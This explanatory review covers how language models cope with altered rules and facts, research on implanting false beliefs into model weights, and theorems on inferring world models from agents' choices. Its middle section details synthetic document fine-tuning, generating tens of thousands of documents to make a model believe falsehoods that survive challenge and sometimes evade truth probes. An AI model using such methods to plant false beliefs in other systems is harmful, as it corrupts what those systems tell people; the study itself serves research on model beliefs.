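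The chess result is especially clear. Half the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4 barely beat that even though it always gave the correct starting squares for the knights and bishops. But passing the check shows only that a model can apply the rule once. A program may use list positions many times, and a model that got each use right 90% of the time would get ten in a row right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Some of the gap may come from occasional errors that accumulate over repeated uses of the rule.

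GPT-4 also followed a new rule better when that rule was more common in text. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which programmers use, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, which are closer to base 10. On the compass task, it scored 71% when north and south were swapped but only 9–24% under the other rearrangements. Wu and colleagues suggest that plotting software with an upside-down vertical axis may have made this swap familiar.

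### Reciting and reasoning can coexist

Performance under the default and changed rules was correlated. Chords that were harder for GPT-4 on a normally tuned guitar were also harder on a retuned one, longer sums were harder in every base, and models that did better on the default tasks usually did better on the changed ones. A model that only recited would not be expected to show this pattern, since what it had memorized about the default task would not help under a new rule. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can coexist in one model.

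Longer sums show how hard it is to distinguish memorisation from a learned procedure for addition. When the numbers went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues take the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. However, there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised most of their sums. The results would fit at least as well if GPT-4 had learned a procedure for addition but had far more training on it in base 10.

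Adding 16 worked examples to the prompt also raised GPT-4's accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8. Wu and colleagues stress that the improvement was levelling off before accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 had caught up with base 10. Still, the gap between base 10 and base 9 shrank from about 60 points to under 12 without any change to the model's weights, so GPT-4 was capable of much higher accuracy in base 9 than it first achieved.

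### Newer models and altered physical laws

Models from 2025 and 2026 do well when they only have to read off a changed fact or find a single altered law in isolation. They still lose accuracy when a change has consequences over several steps, and they often miss changes that nobody points out. The newer tests use different tasks from the older ones, so they don't show whether current models would still do worse in base 9 than in base 10.

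Several of these tests alter a law of physics and require the model to discover the new one by experiment. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives the example of gravity weakening with *r*^1.5 instead of *r*². If a model doubles the distance between two masses, the force should fall to 1/4 of its original value under Newton's law, but to 1/2^1.5 ≈ 0.35 of it under the altered law. A model that treats Newton's exponent as contingent can measure this ratio and correct the formula.

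Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, made 108 altered laws from 12 real ones, including gravitation, Hooke's law for springs and Snell's law of refraction. The model chooses the inputs of each experiment, sees the results and submits a formula. The formula counts as correct if it has the right structure, whatever the values of its physical constants. In the simplest setting, the experiment measures the altered law directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the model has to work backwards from the final output using other equations that it receives. GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy, 72.9%, which breaks down as follows:

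| Alteration of the law | Law alone | Simple system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92.4% | 94.4% | 68.8% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 83.3% | 47.2% |
| Hard | 83.3% | 65.3% | 29.9% |

In the bottom row, the altered laws are the same in all three columns, but accuracy falls by 53 points as the system around them becomes more complex. In the first column, where only the law changes, accuracy falls by 9 points. GPT-5's main difficulty was therefore extracting the law from a complicated experiment, and there is little sign in the scores that it kept using the textbook formula. Every law in the test is altered, so the scores don't show how much better GPT-5 would have done with the real ones. Models that don't reason at length before answering did far worse; GPT-4.1 averaged 5.3%.

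Giving GPT-5 a tool for running code lowered its average slightly, to 69.6%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models use the tool to refine a formula that already fits fairly well instead of looking for a better one, though they call their evidence only correlational.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. The prompt states that the laws may differ from our own. To pass, the model must accurately predict the paths of new particles and explain the law well enough to satisfy a grading scheme written by experts. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and 50.0% within five attempts. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 21.7% and 36.4%.

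GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions than Claude Opus 4.7, but its explanations stopped improving noticeably after four rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers. As with the orbit models, accurate prediction did not guarantee that the model had found the law. Claude Opus 4.7's failures were more often problems with designing experiments or checking its own work. In one case, a model missed a force that varied with time because it had measured at too few moments. This doesn't show that the model treated constant forces as a fixed rule, because it may have been open to a varying force but not tested for one.

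### When nobody says that the rules have changed

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, did not warn models that the rules might have changed. Their test, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invites it to explore freely. One law is altered in 14 of the 15 scenes. In one, a force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object pauses that force for ten units of time. A discovery counts only if the model's report states the law correctly and its experiments support everything it claims.

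GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to look for a law, warned it that laws might be altered and added a clue about the scene, it made a discovery in 12 of 42 runs (28.6%). With so few runs, chance could account for the difference. Even if the effect is real, the experiment can't show how much of it came from the warning, because the researchers added the clue at the same time.

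Claude Opus 5 scored zero because none of its reports met the standard of evidence, but it identified the altered law in 16.7% of runs, almost as often as GPT-6 Astra (19.0%). Other models noticed something odd but didn't follow it up. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, saw the red ball start moving again and carried on with its planned tests, whereas GPT-6 Astra postponed a planned test to investigate.

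The models also sometimes reported altered physics where there was none, the opposite of the excessive trust in ordinary physics that Gemini's behaviour could suggest. In the scene with unaltered physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, decided that a grey tile had less friction because a ball rolled further on it, although the ball had already been moving when it was pushed. Some models may therefore be poor at judging when an observation conflicts with a law, whichever laws they treat as fixed.

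### Premises that contradict stored facts

A simpler change is to replace a fact instead of a law. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) gives models database tables that contradict what they learned in training, and compares their accuracy on these tables with their accuracy on the originals. In an invented example, a table might list Lyon as the capital of France. A model can find the capital by reading one cell, but finding the capital's population takes a second step, where the model might use Paris instead of Lyon.

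When the questions were altered, GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy on direct lookups, 10.13 percentage points on questions of medium difficulty and 18.92 points on the hardest, from 77.03% to 58.11%. The original and altered questions require the same steps, so the number of steps alone can't explain the loss. These results are therefore better evidence of interference from stored knowledge than the physics tests are.

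Smaller models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, lose more accuracy. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when problems introduced rules that contradict known facts, accuracy fell from 74.80% to 41.20% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.20% to 36.00% for one with 3 billion. The paper concludes from the models' written reasoning that they were reciting what they had memorised.

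Stored beliefs can also affect tasks in which only logic should matter. Wu and colleagues asked models which premises of a logic problem were true, then checked whether the answers predicted success on the problem. All the models did better when they had rated more of the premises as true, and when the correct verdict matched their belief about the conclusion. A model that judged only whether the conclusion followed from the premises would show neither effect.

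Longer questions are difficult for larger models too. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, open-ended questions about the consequences of a changed premise, and all were far from perfect. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences. A changed premise is probably easier to follow when it is clear what stays the same.

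Some failures that look like a conflict with stored knowledge have a different cause. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests models on computer programs with a variable whose value is either shown or hidden. When o4-mini and QwQ-32B could see the value, they worked out the result of changing an input almost perfectly. When they first had to infer the value from an earlier result, they got fewer than half right. The first task is an intervention and the second is a counterfactual, as in the barometer example. The models could evidently run the program with a changed input, so their difficulty was in inferring the hidden value from the earlier result.

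### The conflict inside the network

Two studies from Zhijing Jin's group looked for this competition inside models. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Pythia prompts that redefine a fact. One such prompt states that Google developed the iPhone and then continues "iPhone was developed by". A model can answer "Google" by copying from the prompt or "Apple" by recalling the fact, and the models usually copied. A few attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another, suppress the copied word. When the researchers increased these heads' attention to "Google", the models answered "Apple" much more often.

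The stored fact had therefore remained available while the model followed the premise, and a small internal change could bring it back. This is good evidence that the stored fact and the premise compete, but only for one-word answers. The hardest table questions involve several steps, and stored knowledge might interfere at any of them.

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), Hong, Jin and colleagues found a direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on questions that need reasoning and on questions that need recall. Lepori and colleagues obtained their modal difference vectors in much the same way. Moving the activations along this direction changed how well the models did on reasoning tasks, so the direction influences their answers. However, it could partly reflect subject matter, because reasoning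 questions are often mathematical and recall questions often concern names and places.

### Too rigid or out of practice?

A low score under a changed rule has at least two explanations. The model may keep applying the old rule, or it may apply the new rule but make mistakes because it has had little practice with it. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two, but the type of error can help to. If a model answers 89 to 27 + 62 in base 9, it has probably stayed in base 10. If it answers 80, which is also wrong, it has used the right base but dropped the carry from the first column.

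GPT-4's drawings contain both kinds of error. Even though it had passed the comprehension check, it sometimes drew a house or a penguin the right way up when the instructions asked for it upside down or rotated, which suggests rigidity. It also struggled to draw a recognisable cake or unicorn at all, which suggests a lack of practice.

The improvement from worked examples also suggests that lack of practice explains much of the arithmetic gap, though the examples may help partly by reminding a model which base to use. A third possibility is that the changed task is harder. A musician who knows a melody in C major may have to recall each note and then shift it to a new key, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that relying on the two-step method may itself be a sign of overfitting to the original key.

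They also expect, but didn't test, that people would do worse under unfamiliar rules when short of time but could adapt if they had enough. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, question the underlying assumption that people reason with abstract models of the world while language models only match patterns. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. The study tests whether people apply a familiar rule consistently when the details change. None of the scenarios changes a rule, so the study bears only indirectly on tasks like base-9 addition.

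People and models both did well when asked whether soup on a stove would get warmer or colder after somebody turned the stove on. When the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to choose "colder". Across all the scenarios, people averaged 71% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma-4-12B, the model whose answers best matched people's, averaged 61%, and its accuracy by category correlated with theirs at 0.89. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention doesn't fully explain the errors.

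Some of the mistakes may be reasonable readings of the scenarios. People usually assume that a storyteller mentions a stove for a reason, so they may infer that it heats the soup. The similarity between models and people is also clearest for models that make many mistakes. The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average, and their answers matched people's less closely.

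Studdiford and Lupyan also found neurons in the models that respond to a scenario's particular content, such as which objects it mentions, and neurons that respond to its abstract causal structure. When they disturbed the neurons' activity, they found that the content-sensitive ones were disproportionately responsible for the match between the models' answers and people's, which is evidence that the models' human-like answers depend on matching content. They could not run the same intervention on people, so the idea that people reason the same way rests on similar behaviour, which different mechanisms could produce.

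These results weaken the common argument that a model must lack a rule if it makes a mistake like the one in the soup question, because a person may understand that a stove heats only what is on it and still get that question wrong. The results don't show whether people and models respond alike to a new rule. To test that, researchers could give both the same base-9 sums, with and without worked examples, and compare how often each gives the base-10 answer and how quickly those errors disappear with practice.

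## False facts trained into language models

A premise in a prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model can still return to the stored fact, as it did with "Apple" in the iPhone experiment. Researchers can instead train a false claim into the weights and see how much of the model's other knowledge changes to fit it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this with 24 false claims in *Believe It or Not* (2025). In most experiments, they trained one claim at a time into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

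They use "deeply believed" to mean only that the model applies a claim to related problems, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Their main method is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). For the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, it works as follows:

1. The researchers start from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim is true, including supporting details and consequences.
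2. A language model lists kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for particular documents.
3. It writes the documents, each about 500 tokens long, then criticises and revises them.
4. The researchers fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model learns to predict the text, as in its original training.

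Variety matters in step 2. Models trained on paraphrases of a single text answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied texts, but were much less likely to use the claim in other problems.

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two other methods, prompting and direct editing of weights. Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions to the model) meant to make the claim convincing, and the researchers used the most effective one. They edited weights with AlphaEdit, which looks for the layer that links a subject to an object, such as France to Paris, and adjusts that layer so the subject leads to a different object. AlphaEdit takes only short factual statements, so they had to break each universe context into many separate edits.

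### A vote and a law of nature

The 24 claims fall into four groups by plausibility:

| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024 |
| Events before the training data end | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane |
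| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but in the invented version it passed by 52% to 48% and triggered a ban on abortion after six weeks. To absorb this, a model would have to change fairly few other facts, such as the law in Kansas and what campaigners elsewhere did next, and could keep its knowledge of how elections work.

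The law of gravity can't change in this way without other facts changing too. The false version is *F* = *G*·*m*₁*m*₂/*r*³, with the cube of the distance in place of the square. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree. Under the real law, its acceleration towards the Earth is 60² = 3,600 times smaller than the apple's, which matches its orbit. Under the false law, it would be 60³ = 216,000 times smaller. If apples still fell as they do now, the Moon would take √60 ≈ 7.7 times as long to circle the Earth at its present distance, or 212 days instead of 27. Changing *G* or the Earth's mass can't fix the mismatch, because it would change both accelerations by the same factor.

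The planets' years would change too. For a circular orbit, *v*²/*r* = *k*/*r*³, where *v* is the planet's speed and *k* the strength of the Sun's pull. The length of the year is therefore

*T* = 2π*r*/*v* = 2π*r*²/√*k*

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so if Earth's year stayed the same, Jupiter's would last about 27 Earth years (5.2²) instead of 12.

Worse, the orbits would not last. If *L* is a planet's angular momentum divided by its mass, which the false law also keeps constant, the planet's distance from the Sun changes according to

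- real law: *r*″ = *L*²/*r*³ − *k*/*r*²
- false law: *r*″ = (*L*² − *k*)/*r*³

Under the real law, the first term grows faster than the second as a planet moves inwards, and this turns the planet back. Under the false law, the two terms grow at the same rate, so nothing corrects a departure from a circular orbit. If the Earth started 1% too fast for a circular orbit, it would be at nine times its original distance from the Sun after ten years, and if it started 1% too slow, it would fall into the Sun within 14 months.

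A model that fully absorbed the false law would therefore have to give up Kepler's ellipses and find a new explanation for why the Earth is still here. Slocum and colleagues ask whether the length of the year changes or some mechanism preserves it, and they use the universe context to settle such questions in advance. This makes the claim more coherent, but a model may then answer a question about a consequence by recalling a document rather than working out the answer.

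Suppose the same method, with the same number of documents, implants the false vote result but not the false law. The difference must then come from what the model learned earlier. One explanation is that many other facts the model learned fit only the real law, and training on the false one leaves most of them in place. The model would then be treating the vote result as contingent and the law as fixed, because those other facts depend on the law.

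### Using the claim elsewhere

Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of task to test whether a claim carries over to related problems. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers excluded answers too ambiguous to classify.

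Prompting and SDF both led models to use the false claims in all three kinds of task, though less so for egregious claims in practical tasks such as coding. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one detail of a story without the rest.

The false law of gravity even affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. That topic is only distantly related to the formula, but a model can give an answer that fits the false law better than the true one without deriving it from the false law. Asking how long Jupiter's year lasts would be a stricter test, provided the training documents don't mention it. An answer of 27 years would suggest that the model had applied the false law, and an answer of 12 years would suggest that it had recalled the true figure.

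Distance from the training material also matters for content other than false facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their views less on questions further from those conversations.

### Under challenge

Prompting and SDF produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The SDF model still said that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model said that voters had rejected it. The same difference appeared on average across the claims.

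In another test, a second model argued against the claim over several turns. The SDF model defended the Kansas result by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the universe context, while the prompted model eventually conceded that its story didn't add up. However, the opponent's arguments in this example were poor. It kept objecting that such a narrow win could hardly have such large effects, and it never cited the real result.

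The SDF models gave up the false claim much more often when they got stronger evidence, in the form of a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the true version. But a search result supporting the false claim also swayed the original model, so this test mainly measures how far models defer to what they read.

After training, the gravity model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but still identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. More generally, SDF models trained on egregiously false claims seldom chose the false world when given full descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side.

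Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and let it use up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the false claim and the truth in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. This would be expected if reasoning brings in related knowledge that conflicts with the egregious claims. But the two egregious claims in this experiment concerned cake baking and a habit of programmers, so it didn't directly test claims about laws of nature.

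### What a truth probe detects

A model might act on a claim while still representing it as false. To check this, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes to separate true from false statements about ordinary topics, such as whether something is a company or a plant, and then applied the probes to the implanted claims. One implanted claim is that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. They applied the probe to the model's activations after the model had picked the inverse-square law in a multiple-choice question, and again after it had picked the inverse-cube law. The implant counts as successful if the probe classifies the inverse-cube answer as true and the inverse-square answer as false.

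Both prompting and SDF did well on this measure except with the most egregious claims. But the prompted models dropped the same claims when challenged, which casts doubt on the measure. The probe may detect what a model treats as true in the current conversation, which may differ from what it would say under pressure.

A harder test used what the researchers call adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Without the implanted true claims, a probe could succeed by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all five about events after the training data ends and three of the five about events before then.

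By this measure, some invented events had become indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, while egregious claims had not. But a probe can pick out a claim even when the model does not disbelieve it. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into simpler features, some responded to false statements, as expected, while others responded to "what if" questions that defy physics, or to things being normal and unsurprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than web pages do, so the probe may partly detect that a claim is surprising.

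Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different internal check. They trained 25 SDF models from Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. They applied a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely in the output, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words were about as weak for a model's own implanted claim as for true facts, but stronger for false claims it had not been trained on. This is fairly good evidence that the models did not internally represent their implanted claims as false.

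The lens and the standard probes gave different results for prompted claims. When the original Qwen model received a false claim in its prompt, words for falsity appeared strongly in the lens output, whereas the standard probes had classified most prompted claims in Llama as true. The models and prompts differ, so neither result refutes the other, but the discrepancy is another reason not to rely on a single truth probe.

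### Well connected or often repeated?

The comparison of the vote with the law has a serious confound. Physics textbooks and web pages state the inverse-square law repeatedly, while the Kansas vote took place shortly before the model's training data ended. The model's belief in the law may be hard to change because the law appears so often in its training data, rather than because other knowledge depends on it.

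Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions predicted success well, with an *r*² near 0.6 for most measures. This result can't distinguish between the two explanations, because frequent repetition of the true answer and its connections with other facts would both lower that probability.

A model's resistance to a false claim seems to depend more on how firmly it held the true version than on whether the true version is a law. The egregious claims include a third main island of New Zealand and a Berlin Wall built only in late 1989, neither of which breaks a law of nature. The claim about Roman concrete is a general claim about chemistry, yet SDF implants subtle falsehoods like it fairly well. Researchers could test this more cleanly by matching true claims for frequency and varying how much depends on them. Texts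 mention the date of Christmas constantly, for example, but moving it by two days would disturb far less than changing the law of gravity. If the law were harder to replace even when the two were matched for frequency, its connections to other facts would be the likelier reason.

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice made training less effective at implanting the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. The only training that failed to implant claims from any group used chats in which the model had instructions to pretend that the claim was true.

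Sutradhar and Roger also found that most egregious claims are hard to implant. Their examples again mix laws with other facts, from light travelling more slowly than sound to New York being the capital of Canada, so the replication has the same confound. They then trained a single model on thousands of false claims, with each claim stated in a tag before its documents, and tested it by putting new claims in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the new claim as the model's own knowledge was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Training can evidently make a model's answers about a wide range of facts depend on the tag's contents, although these models abandoned the claims under pressure more often than SDF models did.

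They report a side effect of SDF that complicates the measures of depth. The SDF models were worse than the original at telling real things from made-up ones, including famous fictions such as Hogwarts and invented names such as "orrenite", even though their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics had not fallen. A model might therefore accept a consequence of its implanted claim partly because it has become more likely to accept made-up things in general. The Jacobian lens gives some evidence against this, since the SDF models still registered other false claims as false. Asking the gravity model about Kansas and the Kansas model about gravity would test this behaviourally.

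## What an agent's choices reveal about its model of the environment

Slocum and colleagues inferred what their models took to be true partly from what the models did, such as the temperature they wrote into code for a smart oven. Other researchers have worked out mathematically how much can be inferred in this way about agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve something. An agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation.

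Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show that if an agent does well across a wide enough range of tests, an observer can work out facts about its environment from the agent's choices alone. These results suggest that a capable agent needs a world model, whereas the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to sensory input. A third result, from some of the same researchers, shows that an observer can conclude little from a narrower range of tests.

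### Choices when the environment changes

The first theorem uses the idea of regret, which is how far an agent's average score falls short of the best possible:

*δ* = E[*U* under the best policy] − E[*U* under the agent's policy]

Here *U* is the score. An agent that averages 8 points where the best policy averages 10 has a regret of 2.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps its regret low across many distribution shifts, which are changes in how often things happen in its environment. They model each shift as an intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it in some other simple way. They also allow mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a stated probability. The agent knows which shift or mixture it faces. They prove that the best policies for all these mixtures determine which variables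 affect which, and with what probabilities, for every variable that influences the score.

The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. As an invented example, suppose an agent decides each day whether to send out a boat, without seeing the barometer. Sailing earns 1 point in calm weather and loses 1 in a storm, and staying in port earns 0, so the agent should sail if the chance of a storm is below 0.5. As before, pressure is low on three days in ten, and low pressure always causes a storm.

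An experimenter now announces that she will force a storm with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of a storm becomes *q* + (1 − *q*)·0.3, which reaches 0.5 when *q* is about 0.286. An observer who knows the scoring and sees the agent stop sailing at that value can solve for the 0.3.

To test what the agent has learned about causes, the experimenter repeats the test with another variable held fixed. If she nails the needle to "low", the agent should still switch at 0.286, because the reading doesn't affect the weather. If she could force the pressure low, the agent should stay in port whatever *q* is. An agent that had learned only the correlation would stay in port in both cases. With the needle nailed and no forced storms, it would lose 0.4 points a day, the average value of sailing. Regret under shifts therefore reveals when an agent treats a correlation as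 a cause.

The theorem requires that the agent's decision not affect the variables that determine its score, just as sailing doesn't affect the weather. This condition holds for forecasting and classification but not for a robot that moves objects. The best decision must also depend on the environment. If staying in port were always best, the agent's choices would reveal nothing about its model. The theorem doesn't hold in a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the scores but never their average.

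The recovery also works approximately for imperfect agents. When regret is small, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, although weak causal links may be missed. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low. They tested the recovery on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with only two hidden yes-or-no variables.

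The premise is hard to satisfy because it includes every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. Real tests, such as the forced detours in the taxi experiments, cover only a few shifts, so passing them supports a correspondingly smaller part of the conclusion.

### A bet on ten attempts

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals and keep the environment the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

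A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. In this theorem, the failure rate *δ* is the largest shortfall allowed, as a proportion of the best possible chance.

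Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to find this number from the robot's choices:

1. The observer offers a goal with two alternatives. The robot can press a green button and then open the door at most *k* times in ten attempts, or press a red button and then open it more than *k* times.
2. The observer notes which button the robot presses first.
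3. The observer raises *k* by one and asks again, until the robot switches from red to green.

The robot must use the same action in every attempt, so it can't influence the number of successes. It can only bet on the likelier outcome.

| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
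| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

A competent robot first presses green at *k* = 7, and the algorithm uses that value to estimate the probability as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. Any true probability from roughly 0.65 to 0.74 would make the robot switch to green at the same *k*, so ten attempts can't determine it more precisely.

In general, if *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* the estimate, the theorem states that

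|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because it has one subgoal for the button and two for each attempt (getting to the door and trying it, then getting the required outcome). For a perfect agent and *P* = 0.7, the bound on the error is 0.145. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a depth of about 4,200, or 2,100 attempts. The observer needs only the robot's first move, so the robot never has to make those attempts, but it does have to choose well when offered such a goal.

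The method works even when the agent is fairly incompetent. If the robot pressed red at *k* = 7, its chance of success would be at most 0.38, which is 38% below the best available chance of 0.62. A robot with a failure rate under 38% must therefore switch in the same place as a perfect one. With a failure rate of 50%, it could switch anywhere from *k* = 6 to *k* = 8.

The theorem guarantees little about rare transitions. When a transition has a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 21 is about 0.03, three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions at that depth without having learned anything about such transitions.

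The theorem is somewhat unsurprising, because these goals are in effect questions about probabilities, and an agent that answers them well must know the probabilities. The proof requires the agent to be competent only on a small family of either-or goals, so the theorem is only as interesting as the claim that a general agent would handle that family. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes that claim easier to accept by using simpler goals with two alternatives, such as several successes in a row or several failures in a row.

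### Recovering a model from simulated agents

Richens and colleagues used these simpler goals in their experiments. For the stiff door, the observer would offer the robot a choice between ten successes in a row and *k* failures in a row. Ten successes have a probability of 0.028, two failures 0.09 and three failures 0.027, so the robot switches to choosing the successes at *k* = 3. The algorithm then solves *P*¹⁰ = (1 − *P*)^2.5, which gives *P* ≈ 0.72.

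The test environment had 20 states, 5 actions and random transition probabilities. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these amounts.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
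| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error. Most of the remaining error probably comes from what the agents had learned, which further questioning cannot correct.

Agents at every level of training failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, which suggests the method is useful even when the conditions of the proof aren't met. But the agents had an explicit model, estimated from their training steps, and chose actions by planning with it. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model, the kind Brooks had in mind, ends up with the same information.

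### What the theorem leaves open

A short-sighted agent needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its very next step must achieve, we can't infer any limits on the transition probabilities from its choices. This is because, if every action has the same effect, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Something similar happened in practice with the taxi models, which produced nearly perfect next turns despite having a very poor street map.

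The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent stores the information. It proves that the policy contains enough to reconstruct the probabilities, which would also be true of an enormous table listing the right button for every goal. Like the tic-tac-toe table that Li and colleagues described, such a table would not be a separate model. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. However, their method doesn't need a probe, which could have learned the information itself, and it works on a system whose activations nobody can inspect.

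Competence at many goals also doesn't show what an agent would treat as fixed if the environment changed. The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities never change, and knowing them leaves some causal questions open. For example, an agent could know exactly how often each combination of air pressure and barometer reading follows each of its actions without knowing whether the pressure causes the reading or the reading causes the pressure. It would need to know this to predict what would happen if someone fixed the barometer's needle in place. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

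The original proof also assumes that agents see the full state and never act at random, but both assumptions can be partly relaxed. Cifuentes extends the proof to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. At a failure rate of one half, an agent's choices may carry no information, because tossing a coin between the green and red buttons always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success.

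The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. The agent can press a button and then move at random, and it will eventually have tried the door ten times, perhaps without knowing it. Only the first choice requires knowledge, and that choice still depends on the odds. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent were penalised for slowness. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing its environment.

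### Agents that are good at some goals

Real agents are better at some goals than others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that never randomises, and that chooses based only on the goal and the current state, cannot keep its failure rate below a fixed level on goals of every depth. Small weaknesses can compound over long goals. If an agent completes a step 99% as often as the best policy would, it completes a hundred such steps in a row only 37% as often.

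This is consistent with the theorem about goals, which applies at any particular depth and needs only some of the goals. But no imperfect agent of this kind will meet the conditions at unlimited depth, which weakens the case for expecting an arbitrarily accurate model of everything.

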